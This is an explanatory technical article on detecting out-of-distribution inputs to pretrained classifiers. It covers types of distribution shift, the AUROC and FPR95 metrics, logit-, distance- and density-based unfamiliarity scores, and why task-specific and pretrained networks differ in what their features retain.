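# Foundation models and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs

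## What does out-of-distribution mean for a pretrained model?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying inputs that a machine-learning model's task did not prepare it for. A system that can do this can reject such an input or pass it to a person instead of acting on a guess. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017. The field grew out of the observation that deep networks often give confident labels to inputs that belong to none of their classes.

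Researchers first studied out-of-distribution detection mostly in networks trained from scratch on labelled data for one task. Many classifiers now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data and then used, frozen or adapted, for many tasks. Pretraining complicates the meaning of "out of distribution" because such a classifier has learned from both the pretraining data and the task data, and an input can lie outside one and inside the other.

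A classifier for CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, assigns images to 100 classes, which include sunflowers, turtles and pickup trucks but not automobiles. Suppose it receives a photograph of an automobile, an example also used in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021). The classifier has no output for "none of these", so it will spread its probability over the 100 labels, and could understandably mistake the automobile for a pickup truck. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, working alongside the classifier, scores how unfamiliar the photograph is and rejects it if the score passes a threshold.

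### Kinds of shift

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to the distribution that defines the task, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. In image classification, the set of classes usually defines that distribution. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) applies the rule strictly, counting an image as OOD only if no object from an ID class appears anywhere in it, including the background. A photograph of an automobile parked beside a sunflower would therefore not be OOD if either object belonged to an ID class.

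Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. Yang and colleagues write the data as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. Covariate shift changes P(X) but not the set of labels, as when known content appears in a new style or condition. Semantic shift introduces new labels, which changes P(Y) and, with it, P(X). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. In its driving example, a vision system's first bicycle is a semantic shift, and familiar traffic at night is a covariate shift. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the automobile is a semantic shift and a blurred turtle is a covariate shift.

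By the usual convention, a detector should flag only inputs from classes the classifier lacks, such as an automobile. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry dog as ID for a classifier that has a dog class, since the right answer is still "dog". A detector that rejects every blurred image is therefore wrong, even though its score tracks a real change in the input. The convention does not suit every application, so what counts as OOD is partly a decision for whoever sets the task. Yang and colleagues offer an alternative definition, under which the detector should catch any input that the model cannot generalise to or that its designers do not want it to generalise to. For medical images, that may well include a scan of a known condition from an unfamiliar machine.

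OOD inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the task's classes. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, Fort and colleagues use CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD example, because its ten classes, such as automobile and bird, are absent from CIFAR-100 but similar in kind to the classes there. Their far-OOD example is SVHN, a set of house-number digits from street photographs. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, separates the two by type of shift: near-OOD sets differ from the task only in content, while far-OOD sets also look plainly different. A detector can therefore use appearance as well as content to flag the digits, but has only content to go on for the automobiles. ImageNet's 1,000 diverse classes make near and far harder to separate by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD test sets by how badly the detectors of 2023 did on them and called the harder sets near-OOD.

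### The parts of the network

A modern classifier has a backbone and a head. The backbone is a large pretrained network that turns an image into features, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The head is a small classifier, often a single linear layer, that turns the features into one raw score (a logit) per class. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Detectors can compute an unfamiliarity score from either the features or the logits.

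An engineer can adapt a backbone to the 100 classes by training a linear probe, which freezes the backbone and fits only a linear head, or by fine-tuning, which updates the backbone's weights as well as the head. With a linear probe, the automobile's features stay as they were after pretraining, and only the boundaries between the 100 classes are new. Fine-tuning also changes the features, including those of automobiles, even though the task's data contain no automobiles to guide the change.

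### Pretraining data, task data and test inputs

With a task-specific network, there are two distributions to compare, that of the training data and that of the test inputs. A pretrained classifier adds a third, the pretraining distribution. Suppose the backbone in the running case was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of web photographs in about 21,000 categories, including many kinds of car. The engineer then trains a head on CIFAR-100, and a user submits a sharp web photograph of an automobile. The photograph is outside the task's distribution because CIFAR-100 has no automobile class, but it is well within the pretraining distribution.

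In *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) use the term PT-OOD for out-of-distribution inputs that resemble the pretraining data in both content and appearance. They found that the method of pretraining strongly affects whether a detector catches these inputs. An input can be inside the pretraining data to a greater or lesser degree. The small, low-resolution automobiles of CIFAR-10, for example, do not qualify as PT-OOD for a backbone pretrained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, even though those photographs include many cars.

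Bitterwolf and colleagues report a real case similar to the automobile example. The standard ImageNet task has a class for sea lions but none for fur seals, while the larger ImageNet-21k has both. A classifier trained on ImageNet-21k correctly labelled 92% of photographs of the Galápagos fur seal and mislabelled only 6% as sea lions. Yet the strongest detector in the study, which used a backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then adapted to the standard 1,000 classes, accepted 98% of these photographs as ID. Pretraining on a category evidently does not guarantee that a detector will flag it.

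In CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions in a shared feature space, the classification task is completely separate from pretraining. A user can turn CLIP into a classifier by typing a list of class names, with no further training. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines an OOD input for CLIP as one that belongs to none of the classes the user named, whatever the pretraining data contained. For example, a photograph of a car can change from OOD to ID when the user adds "automobile" to the list, even though the network's weights stay the same.

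Language models involve still more distributions, because developers usually pretrain them on text, then tune them on pairs of instructions and responses, then train them again on human preferences. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining OOD separately for each stage. In its example, a coding request in an unusual format may be in-distribution for the pretraining text but OOD for the instruction data, so the model fails to follow the instruction although it has the relevant knowledge. The definition doesn't specify how unlikely an input must be, or at which stage, to count as OOD. Wang and colleagues also stress that developers often keep the pretraining data private, so outsiders cannot check an input against it. Outsiders can check an input against the task, which is a good reason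 to keep the task as the reference point.

The same obscurity makes a good result harder to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, says that pretraining widens coverage and yields reusable features, but that a model can also look robust merely because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goal or the mode of interaction changes.

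### Inductive bias

A model trained on CIFAR-100 relies on inductive bias to place the features of an automobile, because the dataset's 100 classes do not determine where those features should fall. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined this bias in 1980, in a passage quoted by *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. Mitchell showed that a learner without such a bias can do no better than memorise.

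In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were also smaller. The pictures could therefore be classified by shape, by number of white pixels, or by position. The network, a simple fully connected one, learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes moved. A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because it applies the same filters all over an image. Since the three rules give the same answers on familiar inputs, ordinary test accuracy cannot show which one a network has learned, but testing on unfamiliar inputs can.

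In a foundation model, inductive bias has several sources:

- The pretraining data determine which distinctions the network had occasion to learn, such as that between a car and a pickup truck.
- The training objective determines which distinctions paid off. Predicting class labels draws images of one class together, whereas matching captions favours whatever people mention in captions.
- Architecture makes some rules easy and others impossible, as with the stars and moons.
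- Scale, in parameters and in data, affects how many fine distinctions the network can pick up and keep.
- Optimisation, meaning the procedure that adjusts the weights, affects which of the many solutions that fit the data the training arrives at.

Counting pretraining data as a source of bias uses the term more broadly than textbooks do. In the textbook sense, bias is what a learner brings to its data, as distinct from the data themselves. But pretraining is over before the model receives its first CIFAR-100 image, so for that task its effects are part of what the learner brings. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) lists the initial weights among the sources of a network's bias, and pretraining changes those weights: fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, while training from scratch starts from random ones. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use the broader sense explicitly in *What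 Has a Foundation Model Found?* They treat a pretrained model as a learning algorithm that takes in a small dataset and returns a prediction rule, and they identify its inductive bias with the rules it tends to return.

Their main experiment is also evidence that pretraining does not always leave the bias one would hope for. A network that had learned to predict planetary orbits accurately, even in solar systems new to it, was fine-tuned to predict the forces on the planets. The rule it learned bore no resemblance to Newton's law of gravitation. Such a bias is at least not fixed, since fine-tuning can still change the pretrained weights. It fits what Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls a "soft" inductive bias, a preference among solutions that fit the data rather than a limit on what a model can represent.

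### Two measures and the main test sets

Most studies report detection with two numbers, and six photographs are enough to compute both. Suppose a detector for the CIFAR-100 classifier gives these scores, where higher means more unfamiliar:

| Photograph | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sunflower | ID | 0.1 |
| Turtle | ID | 0.3 |
| Automobile | OOD | 0.4 |
| Pickup truck | ID | 0.6 |
| Dog | OOD | 0.7 |
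| House number | OOD | 0.9 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unfamiliar than a random ID input. Three OOD and three ID photographs make nine pairs. The OOD photograph scores higher in every pair except the automobile and the pickup truck, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. A detector that scored at random would get 50%.

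FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs; lower is better. With only three ID photographs, the threshold has to accept all three, so it must be just above 0.6. The detector then also accepts the automobile, one of the three OOD photographs, and the FPR95 is 33%. If the pickup truck scored 0.8 instead, the AUROC would drop to 7/9, or 78%, while the FPR95 would double to 67%, because a threshold high enough to accept the truck also accepts the dog. A few unusual ID inputs can therefore change FPR95 a great deal.

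The definition of FPR95 follows Bitterwolf and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues instead set the threshold to detect 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of ID inputs it wrongly rejects. On the altered scores, this gives 33% instead of 67%, so FPR95 figures from the two conventions are not comparable. AUROC is the same under both.

When Fort and colleagues wrote in 2021, the best published AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images was about 85%, compared with close to 99% for telling them from the house numbers. They also tried the near-OOD task themselves, by eye, and reached about 96%. That is a rough estimate of human performance, and the set-up favoured them because they had only the ten CIFAR-10 classes to remember.

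A handful of image collections recur throughout this research:

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each hold 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, in 10 and 100 classes.
- ImageNet, in its standard version ImageNet-1K, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and serves both as a task and as pretraining data.
- SSB-hard is a near-OOD test for ImageNet-1K, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories of ImageNet-21k, though Bitterwolf and colleagues found objects from the 1,000 classes in many of them.
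- NINCO, which Bitterwolf and colleagues built in response, has 5,879 images in 64 classes, each checked by hand to contain no object from the 1,000.

Both ImageNet tests remain in use: *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) includes them among its test sets.

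## How is an unfamiliarity score computed from a network?

The most common unfamiliarity scores are post hoc, which means they work on a trained network without retraining it. They use either the feature vector z or the logits f₁, …, f_K of the K classes. Papers usually define a confidence score, which is high for familiar inputs, and its negative is the unfamiliarity score.

### Scores from the logits

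The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". The detector exponentiates each logit, divides by the total and keeps the largest result:

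maximum softmax probability = the largest exp(f_c) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)) over all classes c

An input counts as unfamiliar if the classifier's highest output for it is low. Computing this score requires no extra data and adds almost nothing to the classifier's running time.

The number is misleading as a probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average. Real digits usually got a higher probability, so the AUROC for telling them from the noise was 90%. Detection depends only on this ranking, which was often good. It was much weaker for unfamiliar inputs that were close to the training data. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was 80% for words from tweets and 61% for words from weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

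The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because its output depends only on the differences between them. Suppose a classifier with three classes produces the logits (2, 0, 0) for one input and (12, 10, 10) for another. The maximum softmax probability for the first is exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1 + 1) = 7.39 / 9.39 = 0.79. For the second, every exponential is larger by a factor of exp(10), which cancels in the division, so the result is also 0.79.

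The maximum logit preserves the overall level of the logits, giving 2 and 12 for these inputs. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) found in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that it beat earlier methods on all their large-scale tasks, some with hundreds of classes. One possible reason is that some classes are similar. CIFAR-100 has separate classes for pickup trucks and buses, and a blurry truck might get a logit of 10 for both and 0 for everything else. Its maximum softmax probability would then be about 0.5, which suggests an unfamiliar input, while its maximum logit of 10 would still suggest a familiar one.

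Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use all the logits instead of only the largest. Their energy score is

E(x) = −log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

and higher energy means more unfamiliar. (The general formula includes a temperature parameter, which drops out when it equals 1.) The energies of the two inputs above are −2.24 and −12.24, close to the negatives of their maximum logits. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes negative energy as a smooth approximation of the maximum logit, which is why the two scores behave alike. Negative energy is never below the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most log K, or 4.6 for 100 classes.

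Liu and colleagues also derive an identity that links the three scores:

log(maximum softmax probability) = energy + maximum logit

For both inputs above, adding the energy and the maximum logit (−2.24 + 2 and −12.24 + 12) gives −0.24, the logarithm of the maximum probability, 0.79. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so adding the two cancels part of the signal. In a real example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 image a maximum probability of 1.0 and an image of a house number 0.99. Their energies, −11.19 and −7.11, are much easier to tell apart.

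Across six OOD test sets for the same classifier, the energy score lowered the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the sets, textures and house numbers. The gain was therefore mostly at the strict threshold that FPR95 uses.

Liu and colleagues argue that the overall level of the logits carries information about familiarity because training raises the logit of the correct class, which lowers the energy of ID inputs. But the usual training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax, so adding 10 to every logit would leave the loss unchanged. Trained networks tend to produce a higher overall logit level for ID inputs, but the loss does not guarantee this.

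Later results fit that caution. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared detectors on twelve ImageNet-1K classifiers with different backbones and pretraining. The average FPR95 was 52.7% with the maximum softmax probability and 53.0% with the maximum logit, but the two scores differed much more on some classifiers. The maximum logit lowered FPR95 from 45% to 30% for a large Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but raised it from 55% to 65% for one of the CLIP models.

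### Distance to the nearest neighbours

All logit-based scores can rate an input with very strange features as more familiar than an ordinary one. A linear head computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features, so the logit for "turtle" keeps growing as the features move in the direction of its weights, even far beyond those of any training image. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) makes this argument about the softmax, which can be confident about abnormal inputs far from the decision boundary, and proposes measuring distances in feature space instead.

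The version with the fewest assumptions is the k-nearest-neighbour distance, which Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, compute as follows:

1. Run the task's training images through the backbone, divide each feature vector by its length, and store the results.
2. Do the same for the test input, which gives a vector z*.
3. Measure the ordinary distance from z* to every stored vector, and sort the distances.
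4. Take the k-th smallest distance, r_k, as the unfamiliarity score.

A small r_k means at least k training images lie close by, so the score roughly measures how densely the ID data fill that part of feature space. With k = 1, a single odd training photograph could make a similar OOD input look familiar. Sun and colleagues used validation data to choose k = 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Dividing features by their length is essential because ID features otherwise tend to be longer than OOD features and so can lie far apart.

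On ImageNet, with an ordinary ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) as the backbone, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, against 58.4% for energy. Its AUROC was slightly worse, at 84.4% against 86.2%. The lower average FPR95 came entirely from one of the four OOD test sets, a collection of textures, where the nearest-neighbour score had an FPR95 of 11% against energy's 54%. On photographs of places, its FPR95 was higher than energy's, at 78% against 65%. Distances in feature space and logits evidently detect different kinds of unfamiliarity. Nearest neighbours had a clearer lead in the comparison by Janiak and colleagues, with an average FPR95 of 40.1%.

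The main drawback is the storage required. ResNet-50 represents each image with 2,048 numbers, so the features of 1.2 million training images take up about 10 gigabytes at ordinary precision. Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per image for the whole procedure, compared with 7.0 for softmax or energy scores. When they kept a random 1% of the training images and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, the extra time disappeared and the FPR95 hardly changed.

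### Mahalanobis distance

A detector can also summarise the training features instead of storing them. Lee and colleagues model the features of each class as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud around the class mean. The engineer computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c, and then one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around their own class mean in every direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a test input from class c is

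MD_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

and the unfamiliarity score is the smallest of these distances over all the classes. Every class shares the same Σ. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, fewer than the dimensions of many feature vectors, and a covariance matrix estimated from so few images would have no inverse.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides the squared displacement in each direction by the variance in that direction. Suppose each feature vector has two numbers, the class mean is (0, 0), and the variances are 4 and 0.04. The point (2, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2²/4 = 1, while the point (0, 1) has 1²/0.04 = 25. Although (0, 1) is nearer to the mean in Euclidean distance, it lies five standard deviations away, while (2, 0) lies only one away.

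Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by its link to the softmax. If each class were Gaussian with a shared covariance, the correct class probabilities would have exactly the form of a softmax over a linear head. The link doesn't hold in reverse, because a softmax classifier can work well on features that are not Gaussian. Sun and colleagues tested the features of each class for normality, and the features failed the test. The Gaussian model is therefore an approximation, and its usefulness depends on the backbone.

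Results vary accordingly. With the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues got an AUROC of 55% from this score, barely above chance, which they attribute to the larger number of classes and more complex data. With a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, Fort and colleagues got 95.5% for detecting CIFAR-10 images, against 91.9% for the maximum softmax probability. With a pretrained convolutional network, the two scores performed almost equally, at 81.7% and 81.2%. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) link this inconsistency between models to differences in feature length.

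Published results labelled "Mahalanobis" also differ in which parts of the method they include. Lee and colleagues added two refinements to the distance. One slightly changes the test image to bring its features closer to the nearest class, which requires a backward pass through the network. The other combines distances from several layers, with weights learned on validation data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on house numbers, FPR95 was 68% with the softmax baseline, 45% with the plain Mahalanobis distance and 4% with both refinements, so the plain distance accounts for less than half of the improvement.

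### Global and relative distance

The class means require labels, which an engineer often does not have, for example when the ID data are prompts that users have typed into a language model. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, therefore fit a single Gaussian to all the ID features together, with one mean μ₀ and one covariance Σ₀:

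MD₀(z) = (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

Adding a small constant to each variance ensures that the matrix always has an inverse. This global, or label-free, distance measures how unusual an input is for the task as a whole. It cannot detect that an input falls in a gap between classes if the gap is near the overall mean.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, combine the two distances by subtraction:

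RMD_c(z) = MD_c(z) − MD₀(z)

The relative score is again the smallest value over the classes. In the example with two features, suppose all the ID data together also have mean (0, 0) but larger variances, 9 and 1, because the classes differ from one another. The global distance of (2, 0) is 4/9 ≈ 0.44, and that of (0, 1) is 1. Subtracting these from the class distances of 1 and 25 leaves 0.56 and 24.

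The subtraction makes little difference with two features but matters with hundreds. Ren and colleagues broke the distance down by direction for a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, the OOD images had clearly larger distances than the ID images. In the other directions the two groups had similar distances, but those directions made up a large part of the total and obscured the difference. In directions where the classes do not differ, the variance within a class is about the same as the overall variance, so the subtraction removes their contribution. The subtraction raised the AUROC from 75% to 81%.

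The relative score is a likelihood ratio that compares how well the nearest class fits the features with how well a general background model fits them. The correction helped most when the features had not been adapted to the task. With a frozen Vision Transformer, it raised the AUROC on the same pair of datasets from 67% to 80%. After fine-tuning, the plain distance did slightly better, with 94.4% against 93.1% for the relative score.

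The subtraction can also remove useful evidence. Suppose a third feature has a variance of 1 both within the classes and overall. An input ten units from the mean along that feature gains 100 in plain Mahalanobis distance and nothing in relative distance. The relative score therefore suits near-OOD inputs, which differ from the task's classes in the same ways the classes differ from each other, but it can miss inputs that differ in other ways.

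### Decision boundaries and features

| Score | Uses the classifier's head? | Needs from the ID training data | Needs class labels to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Yes | Nothing further | No |
| Maximum logit | Yes | Nothing further | No |
| Energy | Yes | Nothing further | No |
| k-nearest-neighbour distance | No | Feature vectors of all or some images | No |
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis | No | A mean per class, one shared covariance | Yes |
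| Global Mahalanobis | No | One mean, one covariance | No |
| Relative Mahalanobis | No | Everything the other two Mahalanobis scores need | Yes |

The three logit-based scores depend on the task's decision boundaries, because the same head determines both the boundaries and the logits. If an engineer keeps the backbone frozen but regroups the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader ones, the new head produces new logits, so all three scores change for every photograph. The class-conditional and relative Mahalanobis scores also change, because the class means have moved. The nearest-neighbour and global scores don't change, since they depend only on where the photographs lie in feature space.

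The two groups of scores therefore make different mistakes. A photograph halfway between a pickup truck and a bus lies near a decision boundary, so the softmax will give it low confidence even if the training set contains hundreds like it. A nearest-neighbour detector would accept it in that case. The features of an automobile may lie well inside the region for pickup trucks but away from those of all the actual pickup trucks. A distance score can then detect an automobile that the softmax would miss.

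Feature-based scores can also be computed before a classifier exists. Ren and colleagues could compute Mahalanobis distances on pretrained networks, but not the maximum softmax probability, because those networks had no classification head for the task. Once the backbone is fine-tuned, however, the task's labels also shape the features, so even the nearest-neighbour distance depends indirectly on the labels.

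### Why the likelihood of an input is a poor guide

A seemingly more direct approach is to train a generative model on the ID images, estimate the probability density p(x) of a new image, and reject the image if the density is low. However, generative models can give OOD inputs a higher likelihood than the data they were trained on, which is the opposite of what the detector needs. Barkley and colleagues attribute this finding to 2018 papers by Nalisnick and colleagues and by Choi and colleagues.

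The failure can be extreme, depending on the pair of datasets. Barkley and colleagues reproduce an earlier result for a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD data, the model's likelihood had an AUROC of 9%. This means that when a CIFAR-10 image was paired with a house number, the house number got the higher likelihood about nine times out of ten. With photographs of faces as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the AUROC was 81%.

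Part of the explanation is that a high likelihood does not make an input typical. In a standard Gaussian with d = 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR image, the density is highest at the centre, where every value is zero. But each value in a random sample differs a little from zero, and together these differences put the sample at a distance of about √d, or 55, from the centre. Practically all samples lie in a thin shell at that distance. A detector that scored familiarity by density would therefore rate the centre as the most familiar point, even though samples practically never fall near it.

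A detector can instead test for typicality, flagging inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. In the results that Barkley and colleagues collected, a test of this kind reached 87% on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, but only 55% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where the plain likelihood reached 52%. So typicality explains much of the failure on house numbers, but testing for it helps little with near-OOD images, whose pixel statistics can be almost the same as those of ID images.

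Reconstruction error avoids likelihood but has a similar weakness. A detector of this type adds noise to an image, has a diffusion model trained on ID data restore it, and treats a large error as a sign of unfamiliarity. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows mathematically why this can fail. The average error on OOD images minus the average error on ID images is the sum of two terms. The first reflects the mismatch between the two distributions and is never negative. The second is the difference in how hard the images are to restore, which is negative when the OOD images are easier. If the OOD images are easy enough, their average error is lower than that of the ID images, even with a perfectly trained model. In the same collection of results, two published detectors based on reconstruction scored 39% and 99% on CIFAR-10 against house numbers.

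### Fitting a density to pretrained features

Density estimation works much better on features than on pixels. The Mahalanobis distance is an example, since it equals the negative log density of a Gaussian, apart from constants. Ren and colleagues tried a more flexible density model, a normalising flow, which is a neural network that can represent complicated densities. For their CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, the flow had an AUROC of 76%, against 75% for the Gaussians. Subtracting a background model helped more than the extra flexibility, raising the flow's AUROC to 78% and the Gaussians' to 81%.

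ReSCOPED, the method that Barkley and colleagues introduce, fits a small diffusion model to the features of a frozen backbone. From this model it computes two quantities at z: the slope s(z) of the log density, a vector that points towards denser regions, and κ(z), which measures how sharply the log density curves downwards. Their ratio is

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

For a standard Gaussian, s(z) = −z and κ(z) = d, so T(z) is the squared distance from the centre divided by d. T is close to 1 on the shell where the samples lie, and 0 at the centre. For real features the typical value may not be 1, so the method records which values of T occur in the ID data and scores a new input by how rare its value is in that data. The method needs no labels. The diffusion model has about 8 million parameters and trains in two minutes on one graphics processor. Scoring an input adds 5.4 milliseconds for features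 from Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters.

ReSCOPED reached 97% both for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, using features from the largest tested version of DINOv3, a vision backbone pretrained without labels. The likelihood of pixels had scored 9% and 52% on the same pairs. DINOv3 had also learned from a large collection of other images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using features instead of pixels. ReSCOPED's elaborate density model doesn't explain the gain, because the global Mahalanobis distance did equally well on the same features, with 98% and 97%.

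The success of the global distance is a little surprising, because it rates a feature vector exactly at the mean as the most familiar, which is a mistake according to the shell argument. The mistake does little harm if OOD features rarely fall near the mean, and Barkley and colleagues observed that OOD features moved farther outwards in stronger backbones.

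## Why do pretrained and task-specific networks react differently to shifted data?

A detector that works on a network's features can use only the information those features contain. Training determines what they contain, and learning to predict one set of labels requires much less information than learning from broad data.

### What training on one task leaves out

A task-specific network trained from scratch on one set of labels reduces its loss by learning features that better separate those labels. Representing anything else about the images does not reduce the loss further.

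Suppose a network has to separate cats from trucks and learns a single feature w, which is 1 for a picture with wheels and 0 for a picture without. It classifies every cat and truck correctly. A bicycle also has wheels, so it gets w = 1, like a truck. Any unfamiliarity score computed from the features is some function s(w), so the bicycle and the truck get the same score, whether s is an energy, a Mahalanobis distance or a diffusion model. The AUROC for bicycles against trucks is therefore 50%, and no other choice of s can raise it, because the network has already discarded the difference between the two.

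If we add a second feature c, which is 1 for a picture with a driver's cab, trucks lie at (1, 1), cats at (0, 0) and the bicycle at (1, 0). The distance from the bicycle to the nearest training image is now 1 instead of 0, so a nearest-neighbour detector detects it. But c is redundant for the labels "cat" and "truck" because it equals w on every training image, so a network trained on that task alone may or may not learn it. A network pretrained on pictures that also include bicycles and wheelbarrows needs c, or something like it, to tell them from trucks.

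Real networks have hundreds of features and do not compress their inputs this drastically. Even random initial weights preserve much of the information about the input, and training does not necessarily remove it. The toy case therefore shows how much information a network can lose, but real networks may usually lose less.

An experiment by Vafa and colleagues with the board game Othello suggests that such losses occur. They trained five kinds of network to predict the next move from the moves so far. When two different boards allow the same legal moves, the difference between them matters little for predicting the next move. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned each network on many small datasets that gave every board a random label, 0 or 1. They then measured how well the resulting predictions distinguished different boards, on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). A transformer scored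 0.63 on pairs of boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves. The other four kinds of network also scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves.

Training on the game also made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. Over all pairs of different boards, it scored 0.84 with random weights and 0.62 after pretraining. It did about equally well in both cases at treating identical boards alike (0.71 and 0.70), so pretraining did not offset this drop by making its predictions more consistent.

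### Confidence far from the data

An unfamiliar input can also look more familiar than the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive values unchanged and set negative values to zero. The argument runs as follows:

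1. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so the whole network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it away from the origin along a ray. A ray cannot leave a convex region and enter it again. Since the number of regions is finite, the ray eventually stays in one region for good.
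3. In that last region the logit of class k is f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. Each logit therefore changes at a constant rate, v_k · x.
4. Provided that no two classes have the same v_k, one class has the highest rate for almost every direction x. Its lead over each of the others eventually grows in proportion to α.
5. The softmax depends only on these leads, so the probability of that class approaches 1.

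If the logits of two classes grow with α at rates of 0.3 and 0.1 and have no constant terms, the difference between them is 0.2α. The higher probability is then 0.55 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only delays this rise, so a rule that rejects low-confidence inputs will accept inputs with a large enough α.

Radial basis function networks do not behave like this. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training point x_l. Far from all the training points, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K.

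However, the theorem assumes an unbounded input space, so, as Hein and colleagues note, it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. It also does not distinguish task-specific from pretrained networks, since it holds for ReLU networks whatever their training data. Vision Transformers fall outside the proof because their attention layers are not piecewise linear. Training data can still change how a network behaves in the part of the input space where real images lie. When Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and trained the network to give every class equal probability on them, confidence fell on noise and also on unrelated image collections. Ordinary task training seems to leave a network's outputs on such inputs largely undetermined.

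### Missing features and novel ones

Ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things tend to activate a network's features too weakly, and they rarely resemble points far out on a ray. In 2022 Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that detectors built on deep classifiers respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of novel ones. On this account, a CIFAR-100 classifier gives an automobile low confidence because the features for a pickup truck's open bed are missing, and it needs no feature for automobiles to do so. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses the same vocabulary and classes the maximum softmax probability as a familiarity score.

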